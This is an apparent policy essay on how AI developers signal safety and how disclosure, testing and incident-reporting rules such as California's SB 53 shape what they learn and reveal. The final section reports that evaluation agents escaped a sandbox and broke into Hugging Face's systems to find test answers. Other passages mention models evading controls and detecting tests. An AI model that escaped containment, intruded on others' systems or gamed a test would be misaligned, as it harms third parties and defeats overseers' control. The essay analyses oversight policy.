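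Suppose a safe model is worth 2 to a deployer and an unsafe one is worth 1, and the deployer pays what it expects the model to be worth. The developer can put effort e into assurance, such as documentation and outside reviews, at a cost of e divided by the model's quality. The same effort costs a safe developer less because it has fewer problems to fix or explain.

- An unsafe developer gets 1 if it makes no effort and 2 − e if it copies a safe one, so copying stops being worthwhile once e reaches 1.
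- A safe developer gets 2 − e/2, which is more than 1 as long as e is below 2.

Any required effort between 1 and 2 therefore distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones. The lowest such effort, e = 1, leaves a safe developer with a payoff of 2 − 1/2 = 1.5.

If no developer makes an effort, the deployer pays each one the average, 1 + b, where b is the share of developers the deployer believes are safe. A safe developer prefers the 1.5 it gets by making the effort only if b is below one half. If b is higher, it does better to skip the effort and accept the average payment.

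The model therefore predicts that a trusted industry will offer less proof. If b is 0.4, all safe developers make the effort and the deployer knows which AI models are safe. If b is 0.6, none of them do, and the deployer pays 1.6 for every AI model although 40% are worth only 1. The deployer breaks even on average, but an unsafe AI model may also harm people who had no part in the deal. A scandal that reduced b from 0.6 to 0.4 would lead safe developers to offer proof again. In a trusted industry, an overseer shouldn't be especially suspicious of a developer that offers no such proof, since safe developers don't offer it either.

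The switch at one half follows from neo-optimum, the concept Mylovanov and Tröger use, which in this model selects whichever of the two outcomes the safe type prefers. The intuitive criterion gives a different answer. Suppose b is 0.9, so that everyone gets 1.9 without effort. If an effort of 0.15 convinced the deployer that a developer was safe, a safe developer would get 1.925 by making it and an unsafe one 1.85. Only the safe developer would gain, so the criterion rules out the outcome in which nobody makes an effort. But once all safe developers made this effort, unsafe developers would get only 1 without it and would start copying them. The required effort would then rise to 1, leaving safe developers with 1.5 instead of 1.9. It seems more plausible that they would keep making no effort, but the theory doesn't settle the matter.

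The ratio between the two types' costs matters more than the cost itself. Suppose an act costs a safe developer a fraction k of what it costs an unsafe one. To prevent copying, the act must cost the unsafe developer at least 1. At that minimum, it costs the safe developer k and leaves it with 2 − k, which is more than 1 + b when b is below 1 − k. In the example, k is one half. If k were 0.05, safe developers would prove themselves whenever overseers believed that fewer than 95% of developers were safe. If k were 1, they would never do so.

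AI can shrink this difference in costs. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) studies senders who can use AI to produce the signal. The more able sender saves less by using AI, so in some cases only the less able sender uses it. This changes the cost of imitation and can support pooling, where both send the same signal. For example, a long, careful safety report is weaker evidence of a careful developer if an unsafe one can generate something similar in an afternoon.

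### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The examples here are for AI developers.

| | The cost is the same whatever the developer does later | The cost depends on what the developer does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a testing facility | Reducible cost: a deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its promise |
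| Paid later | Installment cost: years of outside monitoring | Tying hands: a public promise that is expensive to break |

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use these categories to ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would not work, because an aggressive country would accept any such cost that a restrained one would. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive country gains more from avoiding it because it also gets to dominate its rivals later. Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make a country lose more if it acts aggressively, although the loss would have to exceed everything it could gain by doing so.

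Patell and Guest's model is about states, and companies differ from states in ways that matter. If an act costs a safe developer and an unsafe one the same amount, it separates them only if being trusted is worth more than that amount to the safe developer and less to the unsafe one. Suppose trust is worth 1 a year, and that a safe developer keeps it for five years while an unsafe one loses it after a year because of an accident. Spending 3 at the start is then worthwhile only for the safe developer, so the sunk cost distinguishes the two. If nobody ever traces the harm to the model, trust is worth 5 to both developers, and the spending doesn't show which one is safe. A developer that expected to win the AI race so completely that it no longer needed anyone's trust would be in much the same position as the aggressive state in Patell and Guest's model.

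Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions can change when its leaders change or when it gains much more power. This problem is worse for developers, because their type also changes with each new model. A signal about one model may give little information about the next.

Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In a 2017 experiment, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens to go to war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 out of 10.

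| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made the threat more credible. High sunk costs also persuaded people, so the public may give developers credit for large safety budgets even where, in theory, the spending proves little. But the experiment was about threats between imaginary countries, and it measured what people believed, not whether they were right.

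### Which acts cost an unsafe developer more

**Accepting liability.** A promise to pay for harm costs more if harm is more likely. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) models a firm whose product causes no harm with probability θ. Each unit costs kθ to make, where k is now a manufacturing cost, and the firm expects to pay another (1 − θ)γ in liability, where γ is its payment after an accident. A safer product therefore costs more overall if γ is below k, and less if γ is above k. For example, if k is 10 and γ is 2, a product that is harmless 99% of the time costs 9.92 per unit, and one that is harmless 90% of the time costs 9.20. If γ is 50, they cost 10.40 and 14.00.

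A developer could also promise to pay more after an accident than the law requires. Suppose a safe model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, an unsafe one has a 20% chance, and being trusted is again worth 1. A promise to pay 5 after an accident costs an unsafe developer 1 on average, which is just enough to deter it from making the promise. The same promise costs a safe developer only 0.05 on average, so, as in the case above, safe developers keep proving themselves until overseers believe that 95% of developers are safe.

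Courts may not enforce such a promise. Daughety and Reinganum note that to signal safety through a contract, a firm would typically have to accept liability greater than the expected harm, and common-law courts do not enforce agreed damages above that level. The developer may also be unable to pay. If developers could pay at most 3, an unsafe one would expect to lose only 0.6 and would make the same promise as a safe one.

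A developer could deal with the second problem by depositing the money with a third party in advance. Patell and Guest discuss this arrangement, called escrow, for states. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive country can wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips instead of money. A country could keep the chips indefinitely in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize them if it broke its promise. A developer could do the same with some of its own chips, though it would need to trust the host.

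**Giving outsiders deep access.** A developer that gives evaluators the same access as employees loses staff time and risks its trade secrets. Suppose this amounts to an expected loss of 0.3. An unsafe developer also risks exposure. If it has an even chance of being exposed and would lose 2 if it were, its expected loss rises to 1.3, which is more than it gains from being trusted. But this works only if the evaluators can tell someone what they find. If the developer can suppress their report, safe and unsafe developers both lose only 0.3, and both gain overall by offering access. None of the frameworks SaferAI scored rules out such suppression.

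**Binding commitments to pause.** A developer that expects a dangerous test result has more to lose by promising to stop development after one. How much it could lose also depends on its competitors, because even a developer with a fairly safe model may fall behind if it has to stop. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress. They get through it in 18 months, and a common rule on how much they put into research would extend it to 69 months. In the model, one company's restraint does not slow the race because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Overseers can therefore learn about a developer from a unilateral pause even if the pause doesn't make the world much safer.

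The promise also has to be hard to withdraw. Anthropic could drop its unilateral commitment because it had written the rule itself. A contract with customers that penalized it for continuing would be harder to escape, though governments might not welcome such a contract. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

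**Publishing unfavourable findings.** A developer that admits a flaw loses some business, and an unsafe developer may lose more if people then look for other flaws. But an unsafe developer can admit a small flaw and hide a large one. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Companies that disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. If all developers had to report the same kinds of findings, an honest one would no longer stand out for its flaws.

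**Spending on safety.** A large safety budget is the weakest of the five signals, because an unsafe developer with the same revenue can afford the same budget. Patell and Guest add that such spending is less informative if the developer would have paid for it anyway. Much research on making models follow instructions also makes them better products, so any developer has reason to fund it. Some safety spending is more like a reducible cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of investment in models that are easier to interpret. A developer can earn back some of the money if it uses what it learns to find faults, but not if it ignores them. Safety spending may also make the AI model safer, whatever it shows about the developer, and Spence's signalling model leaves out this benefit.

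### When the developer says its model is dangerous

Bad news about a company's own product is usually credible because it hurts sales. This may not hold for AI developers, because dangerous capabilities can also be selling points. A warning may also lead to rules that burden smaller competitors more than the developer, or slow down a race the developer finds expensive. In Gan's model, each company gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger its speed adds, so a company may well race while sincerely wanting a rule that slows everyone.

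In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. They warned that development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Axios noted that the companies had spent years giving such warnings while their business grew enormously. A developer that is frightened but can't stop alone would behave the same way as one that wants publicity, so this history doesn't show that the warnings are insincere.

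*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that practitioners interviewed about detecting loss of control over AI from public sources consistently treated AI companies as interested parties. One said that dramatic accounts of systems "going rogue" may reflect commercial and investor-relations motives as much as real events. The paper recommends checking such accounts against technical evidence that doesn't come from the company.

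These motives affect how much an overseer should trust a warning. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously dangerous, and that the developer would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the developer would warn about a safe model only 5% of the time, a warning raises the probability of danger to 82%. If it would do so 50% of the time, because it likes the attention or wants new rules, the probability rises to only 31%. That is still higher than 20%, so dismissing the warning as marketing would also be a mistake.

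An overseer can learn more by asking who would gain from the proposed response if the warning were false. A developer that asks for a licence requirement its competitors can't afford has an obvious motive to give a false warning. If a developer instead asks for limits on models as capable as its own, and no other developer has such a model, the limits would mainly restrict the developer itself.

### Warnings between competitors

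Competitors have even more reason to be suspicious. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for a delayed response to a change. Both developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action.

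As an example with invented numbers, suppose a safety project costs a developer 2 and prevents a disaster that would cost it 20. If its competitor keeps going, the developer also loses 6 by falling behind. A developer acting alone therefore needs to believe that the risk of disaster is above 40%, since 2 + 6 = 0.4 × 20. If both act, neither falls behind, and the risk only needs to be above 10%. A warning that puts the risk at 25% would justify the project if both developers act, but not if only one does.

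*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose liability. Making developers' behaviour more visible doesn't always help either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model in which faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each company can wait to see whether the other stops. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. In practice, detection may be slow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that competitors can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

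The early-warning paper also finds that a developer that wants its competitor to take a danger seriously may share only its most alarming evidence, which makes the competitor trust all of its evidence less. This is the reverse of a system card that shows only good results, and the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm 60% of the time if there is a danger and 10% of the time if there isn't, and the competitor initially puts the risk at 10%. If the developer ran one monitor and it raised an alarm, the competitor's estimate rises to 40%. If the developer ran 20 independent monitors and showed one alarm, the estimate rises to only 11%, because at least one false alarm was likely anyway. A developer with a real warning should therefore also show the results from monitors that raised no alarm.

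According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the competitor is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But the leading developer will often see a danger first, when its competitors have no comparable model on which to check it.

That developer can still make its warning costly. In the example, it could start the safety project alone at a total cost of 8, which would be worthwhile only if it believed the risk was above 40%. Starting the project is weaker evidence if the developer expects its competitor to follow, because acting then costs it only 2. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed releasing Claude until another company had put out a comparable product, giving up revenue it could not recover. But the lost revenue depended on how well Claude would have sold, not on how dangerous it was, so the delay was better evidence of Anthropic's caution than of any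 particular risk.

A competitor does not need to trust a developer's motives if it can check the developer's warning. The developer could share its test for the competitor to run on the competitor's own models, or let a government body repeat the test on the model that caused the alarm. The two developers could also agree in advance on how to score a warning, so that neither could decide afterwards what counted as severe. The early-warning paper offers a simplified scoring procedure based on a published safety case for AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming means that a model secretly works against its developers.

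## Whether to require disclosure, and why testing must be required with it

If developers' voluntary signals are too weak, a government can order them to disclose what they know. Economists have argued about such orders since the 1980s, and much of the disagreement is about how a duty to disclose affects testing.

### The case for each rule

Opponents of a mandate can argue that unraveling would lead developers with good results to publish them without any law. Markets have also created their own sources of information. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, recount that the Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, that American fire insurers set up a bureau to test electrical devices in 1894, and that John Moody first rated bonds in 1909. A maker of good devices could pay the bureau for a test to distinguish itself from worse competitors. A mandate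 also fixes what developers report, whereas developers who choose for themselves can publish new kinds of evidence as soon as they invent them, which is an advantage when tests go out of date within months.

Supporters of a mandate reply that unraveling often fails in practice, as Dranove and Jin find. Standard reports are also easier to compare. The best argument for a mandate in AI is probably that a deployer looks mainly for information that affects its own profits. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims had no part in the sale, and the deployer had little reason to ask about the risk to them.

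Mandates tend to arrive late. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act followed Upton Sinclair's exposé of the meat-packing industry, and the 1962 drug amendments followed birth defects caused by the sleeping pill thalidomide. Dranove and Jin cite Wilson's (1982) explanation that the benefits of disclosure are spread over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few firms with strong reasons to lobby.

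The case for requiring disclosure would be easy to make if developers' knowledge were fixed, but they also decide how much to find out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) calls a mandate "obviously superior" for the information that firms already have.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose a model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 to deployers, and even the developer doesn't know which. A private test costs 10 and reveals the model's value. Deployers pay what they expect the model to be worth.

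Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests its model must publish the result. If it publishes nothing, deployers know it has not tested, and they pay 50. A developer that tests gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half. That averages 50, or 40 after paying for the test, so no developer tests.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary, nobody tests at first, and deployers pay 50 for a silent developer's model. A developer that tested in secret could publish a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and get 50. That averages 75, or 65 after the cost of the test, so developers start testing. Silence then becomes a worse sign, and deployers pay less for silent developers' models. Once everybody tests, only developers with bad models stay silent, and deployers pay them 0. A developer now gets 40 on average if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it keeps testing, and deployers end up knowing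 the quality of every model.

The developer does better under the mandate, getting 50 instead of 40. A developer with sceptical customers might therefore welcome a disclosure law that doesn't require testing.

With a more expensive test, the outcome depends on what deployers expect. Suppose the test costs 30 and disclosure is voluntary. If deployers expect no testing, a developer gets 45 by testing and 50 by not testing, so it doesn't test. If they expect testing, the developer gets 20 by testing and 0 by not testing, so it tests. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) calls this tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity". Some AI safety tests are expensive, so a voluntary system may need customers or a regulator to first establish the expectation that developers will test.

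### Requiring both

In the example so far, stopping testing does no harm. A worthless model does no damage, so a test costs 10 and only changes the price. A test becomes useful when somebody can act on the result.

Suppose that a bad model also does 60 of harm to outsiders if deployers use it, and that nobody uses a model known to be bad. An untested model does 100 of good half the time and 60 of harm the other half, for an average net benefit of 20. With testing, deployers use only the good models, and the average is 50 − 10 = 40. The test is worth its cost whenever the harm from a bad model is above 20.

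The government could also require both testing and disclosure. The table compares the three rules, first with sceptical deployers and then with naive ones, who pay 50 for the model of a developer that discloses nothing, whatever the rule.

| Rule | Do developers test? | Developer's payoff (sceptical / naive deployers) | Benefit to society (sceptical / naive deployers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | 40 / 65 | 40 / 10 |
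| Mandatory disclosure only | No | 50 / 50 | 20 / 20 |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | Yes | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

Requiring both testing and disclosure achieves no more than voluntary disclosure when deployers are sceptical. When deployers are naive, voluntary disclosure is the worst of the three rules, because developers pay for tests, hide the bad results and sell the bad models anyway.

If a share n of deployers are naive, voluntary disclosure gives society a benefit of 40 − 30n, which is better than mandatory disclosure alone as long as fewer than two thirds are naive. But when the possible harm is larger, fewer naive deployers can do the same damage. If a bad model does 200 of harm instead of 60, one naive deployer in five halves the benefit of voluntary disclosure, from 40 to 20. Requiring both disclosure and testing keeps the benefit at 40, however the deployers reason and however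 large the harm. A regulator rarely knows how sceptical deployers are, so this is a strong reason to require both.

The European Union already does so for the most capable models on its market. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the EU AI Act requires developers to test these models, including with simulated attacks. Under an accompanying voluntary code of practice, developers are expected to report results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out everything it can do.

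### Why economists' verdicts differ

Three well-known papers reach different conclusions about mandates, mainly because they assume different things about what a test costs and who gains from it. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) compare the three in an earlier draft of the most recent paper.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) assume that testing is free. Under voluntary disclosure, firms then always test and publish the results, so a disclosure mandate adds no information and may discourage testing. If the test in the example were free, a developer under a mandate would get 50 on average whether it tested or not, so it would have no reason to test. Even so, voluntary disclosure is not always best in their model, because information can leave consumers worse off.

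Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, assumes that testing is costly and concludes that sellers should have to disclose. Under voluntary disclosure, sellers gather too much information, as in the first version of the example, where every developer spends 10 on a test that helps nobody. Shavell also assumes that the seller captures the whole gain from a sale, so under a mandate sellers weigh the full value of the information against its cost and test the right amount. He reaches a different conclusion for buyers, because a mining company, for example, would have little reason to survey land it hoped to buy if it had to tell the owner about any ore it found.

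Polinsky and Shavell drop the assumption that the seller captures everything. Suppose customers' valuations of a model are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the model costs nothing to produce. It will do each customer either 0 or 60 of harm, with equal odds. A monopolist's maximum profit per potential customer is (100 − harm)²/400. That is 25 if the model is known to be harmless, 4 if it is known to be harmful, and 12.25 if customers expect the average harm of 30. Under a disclosure mandate, testing raises the average profit from 12.25 to 14.5 (the average of 25 and 4), a gain of 2.25.

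The model's largest possible benefit to society is always twice the profit, so the test is worth 4.5 to society. If the test costs 3, it is worth running, but a developer under a mandate won't run it. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer tests, because a silent developer would look harmful and earn only 4. The voluntary rule is better in this case, but the mandate is better with other numbers, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that separates the two cases.

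AI seems closer to this last model than to the other two. Serious safety tests are expensive, and a developer captures only a small part of their value when the harm would fall on people who never bought its product. A developer required only to disclose its results would therefore test too little. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should require them to disclose all of it, but they caution that regulators usually know too little to regulate this well.

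### What the developer already suspects

All three papers assume that the firm knows no more than its customers before it tests, but an AI developer has watched its model train and probably has some idea of how a test would turn out. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) studies this situation with the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to find out.

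Suppose instead that half of developers think their model is 80% likely to be good, and the other half think 20%. Under mandatory disclosure, a confident developer expects 80 − 10 = 70 from testing, after the cost of the test, so it tests. A worried developer expects only 20 − 10 = 10. If it doesn't test, deployers realise that it must be worried but still pay 20, so it leaves its model untested.

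Society, though, gains more from testing a worried developer's model than a confident developer's. If a bad model again does 60 of harm, testing the worried developer's model is worth 38 and testing the confident developer's is worth 2. Bar-Gill and Porat find the same pattern when the main use of a test is to find repairable faults. Under a mandate, some owners of good assets test too much, to avoid looking like the rest, and some owners of bad assets don't test at all.

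In my example, voluntary disclosure would make both groups test, since a silent developer's model would be worth nothing. The worried developers might keep their results private, but they could still use them to repair their models if repair is possible. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive when the seller can make improvements before the sale. AI developers usually can, though one that is late for a release may prefer to sell its model as it is.

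One proposed compromise requires the seller to disclose, but only after the two sides have signed the contract. This encourages more testing than ordinary mandatory disclosure does, but less than voluntary disclosure. A deployer would learn about a fault too late to refuse the model but in time to add filters or restrict what the model can access. If the model might cause a catastrophe, learning about the fault after signing may be too late.

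A customer can also blur the line between the two rules by asking the seller whether it has tested and got bad news. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if the seller must answer truthfully, the question turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. Deployers with enough bargaining power could use such questions to get test results that no law requires a developer to publish.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models an agency that finds only some of the results that firms hide. In the model, better detection reduces hiding but also reduces testing. One reason is that when the agency finds nothing, the public becomes more confident in a firm that discloses nothing, which makes it more profitable not to test.

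In the original example, without fines, every developer tests if inspectors find hidden results less than 60% of the time. Above 60%, there is also an equilibrium in which no developer tests, because one that does can no longer count on hiding a bad result. Dahm and colleagues show that stricter monitoring can make society worse off even when the monitoring is free. A duty to test removes this problem because developers can't respond to better inspection by testing less.

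### What liability can and cannot do

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this makes mandatory and voluntary disclosure equivalent. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so neither a good test result nor silence changes what they will pay. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its liability costs to set the right price.

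Strict liability also helps in the example with harm to outsiders. If the developer has to pay for the 60 of harm, an untested model earns it 50 − 30 = 20 on average. If it tests, it can withdraw a bad model and earn 40, so it tests even under a disclosure mandate that doesn't require testing.

Negligence liability, under which a firm pays damages only if it took too little care, doesn't have this effect. Firms in the model take exactly the care that courts require, so they never pay, and the choice between the disclosure rules is the same as without liability.

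The result for strict liability depends on whether the developer can pay. Suppose a bad model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 60,000 of harm. The average harm is still 60, but a developer worth only 10,000 would go bankrupt if the harm occurred and leave most of it unpaid. Its expected payment is 10 for a bad model and 5 for an untested one. The developer then earns 45 without testing and 40 with it, so it stops testing, although the danger to everyone else hasn't changed. Testing stays worthwhile only if the developer can pay at least 20,000, a third of the possible harm.

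Compulsory insurance could fill the gap if insurers charged more for untested models. But an insurer has to estimate the risk and be able to pay the claim, and insurers may be unable to do either for an unprecedented harm to many thousands of people at once. Victims who cannot expect compensation then have reason to care what the developer knows, so the disclosure rule matters again. Payment also can't compensate people who have died. Liability is therefore most useful for ordinary accidents, and testing duties matter most for disasters that liability can't cover.

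For those ordinary accidents, liability can even lead a developer to volunteer bad news. Polinsky and Shavell note that a strictly liable firm gains by telling customers about a risk if they can reduce it by taking precautions and can lose their compensation if they don't. A developer that had to pay for a chatbot's mistakes would want hospitals to know which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

### Evidence from other industries

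Direct evidence that mandates reduce testing is scarce. The papers above derive the effect from theory and do not measure it.

Drug trials offer little evidence on whether a strict disclosure rule would discourage testing. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. A 2007 US law then required companies to post trial results within a year of finishing. But Dahm and colleagues quote campaigners who say that the regulator rarely fined anyone for breaking this rule. Even if the number of trials held steady under a weakly enforced rule, it might fall under a strict one. Companies also need trials to get a drug approved, so they would keep running those whatever the disclosure rule.

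Spending figures hint at how much that requirement matters. Polinsky and Shavell's draft reports that biopharmaceutical companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, most of it on testing. The top twenty drug makers spent an estimated $800 million in 2003 on monitoring the safety of approved drugs. Developing a drug costs more than monitoring one, so the legal requirement explains only part of the gap, and perhaps a small part.

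Many familiar disclosure rules also require measurement. Dranove and Jin describe car makers that must measure fuel economy before reporting it, health inspectors who visit restaurants, and public companies that must file audited accounts every year. Firms under these rules can't avoid disclosing bad news by staying ignorant, so the rules' success doesn't show that a duty to disclose is harmless without required testing.

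Disclosure rules can also lead to stronger rules. After a series of deadly accidents involving Ford Explorers, a 2000 US law required manufacturers to report how likely their vehicles were to roll over. Dranove and Jin credit the law with helping bring about minimum performance standards in 2005.

### California's internal-use summaries

California's SB 53 has the kind of gap described in the theory. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The law doesn't say how many assessments the developer must carry out or what they must cover. LawAI concludes that a developer can limit what the office learns by assessing these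 risks less thoroughly.

Other parts of the law narrow the gap somewhat. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. If the developer promises in its framework to run a test before any extensive internal use, it can't legally skip that test. But the developer decides how much to promise. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* notes that the law neither defines an adequate assessment nor requires specific tests. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have banned the deployment of models that failed defined safety tests.

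Legislators also removed two features that would have helped. A July 2025 version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments also took internal-use assessments out of the public reports and replaced them with the confidential summaries, according to a later Assembly analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

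For a model on sale, a confidential disclosure duty may discourage testing less than a public one, because customers don't see bad results. An internal model has no customers to pay more after a good result or less when a summary is thin. Its developer therefore doesn't face the scepticism that makes everyone test under voluntary disclosure, but can expect questions from the state if it reports a serious risk.

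Developers have their own reasons to test internal models, which can damage the company's code or leak its secrets. They would probably run many of these tests even if no law required them. Without a requirement, they are most likely to skip tests for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders and tests that might lead to an expensive delay.

### Minimum tests, incident detection and periodic reports

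The most direct way to stop developers from avoiding bad results by not testing is to require a list of minimum tests. The state could require every large developer, before using a model extensively inside the company, to test whether the model can evade its monitoring or carry out a cyberattack by itself.

Choosing the tests is difficult. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of narrow testing rules. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of tests for AI would go out of date faster than either of these rules, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

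Letting developers choose the tests has its own drawback, however. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to favour simple pass/fail ones. A planner could get better information, and reduce wasteful testing, by raising the standard for a pass. For AI, this suggests that the state should set a demanding standard for a few important tests and revise them often, instead of requiring a long list of easy ones.

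A duty to detect incidents covers what models do in real use, so it could catch behaviour that a model hides during tests. LawAI wants California to require "reasonable incident detection procedures", so that developers cannot avoid reporting incidents by failing to notice them. The duty's effectiveness depends on how well the developer monitors its models. Suppose an internal model tries to get around its controls five times in a quarter. Monitoring with a 20% chance of catching each attempt will catch at least one 67% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, it will do so only 23% of the time. A report of no incidents is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the state also knows how good the monitoring is. Detection also comes after the event, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the first incident could be catastrophic.

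LawAI would also replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk in the law, along with the risks of AI that automates AI research. A developer would have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level it had last reported. Developers could no longer omit a risk simply because they had not assessed it. They could still rate a risk "low" after very little work, however, so periodic reports fix the problem only if the state can question them.

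For that reason, LawAI's most useful proposal may be to let the state direct a developer to investigate specified questions after an incident, and to let the state bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved. If California extended this power to the quarterly reports, the office could order the missing test when a section reported too little testing. It wouldn't need a list of minimum tests that anticipated every danger, and developers would have less to gain from not testing, because the state could require the test later.

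## What should trigger a report, and what the report should contain

Tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, so some governments also require developers to report incidents. Legislators must decide which companies and models this duty covers, which events count, how soon a report is due and what it must contain. Where the wording leaves room for judgement, the developer interprets it first, and it usually knows more about the incident than anyone who might disagree.

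The best test case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part.

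No general federal law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that an American company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless the behaviour leads to something another law covers, such as a leak of personal data. That leaves the laws of a few states and, for companies that sell in the European Union, EU law.

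### Who has to report, and about which models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Some duties, such as summarizing internal-use assessments, apply only to large developers, but the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires every frontier developer to report incidents.

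The compute threshold matters more here than the revenue threshold because developers must report incidents only if they involve frontier models. The law encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. Legislators excluded smaller models to address objections to the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

A developer knows how much computing power it used to train a model, and the state usually doesn't. LawAI points out that public information doesn't show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in was above the law's threshold. If no other model had taken part, OpenAI could have relied on a number nobody outside the company could check to decide that the law did not apply.

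A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Suppose a certain level of hacking ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve that figure every year. After two years it takes 10²⁶, and from then on a developer can build an equally dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings (in the text held by AGORA) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

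LawAI proposes to apply the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that had trained one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models (general-purpose models that can serve many uses), whether released, internal or still in training. It couldn't avoid reporting by disputing a model's size. I think this is the easiest of the proposed changes to defend, because it removes a dispute that the state can't win and doesn't extend the duty to any more companies.

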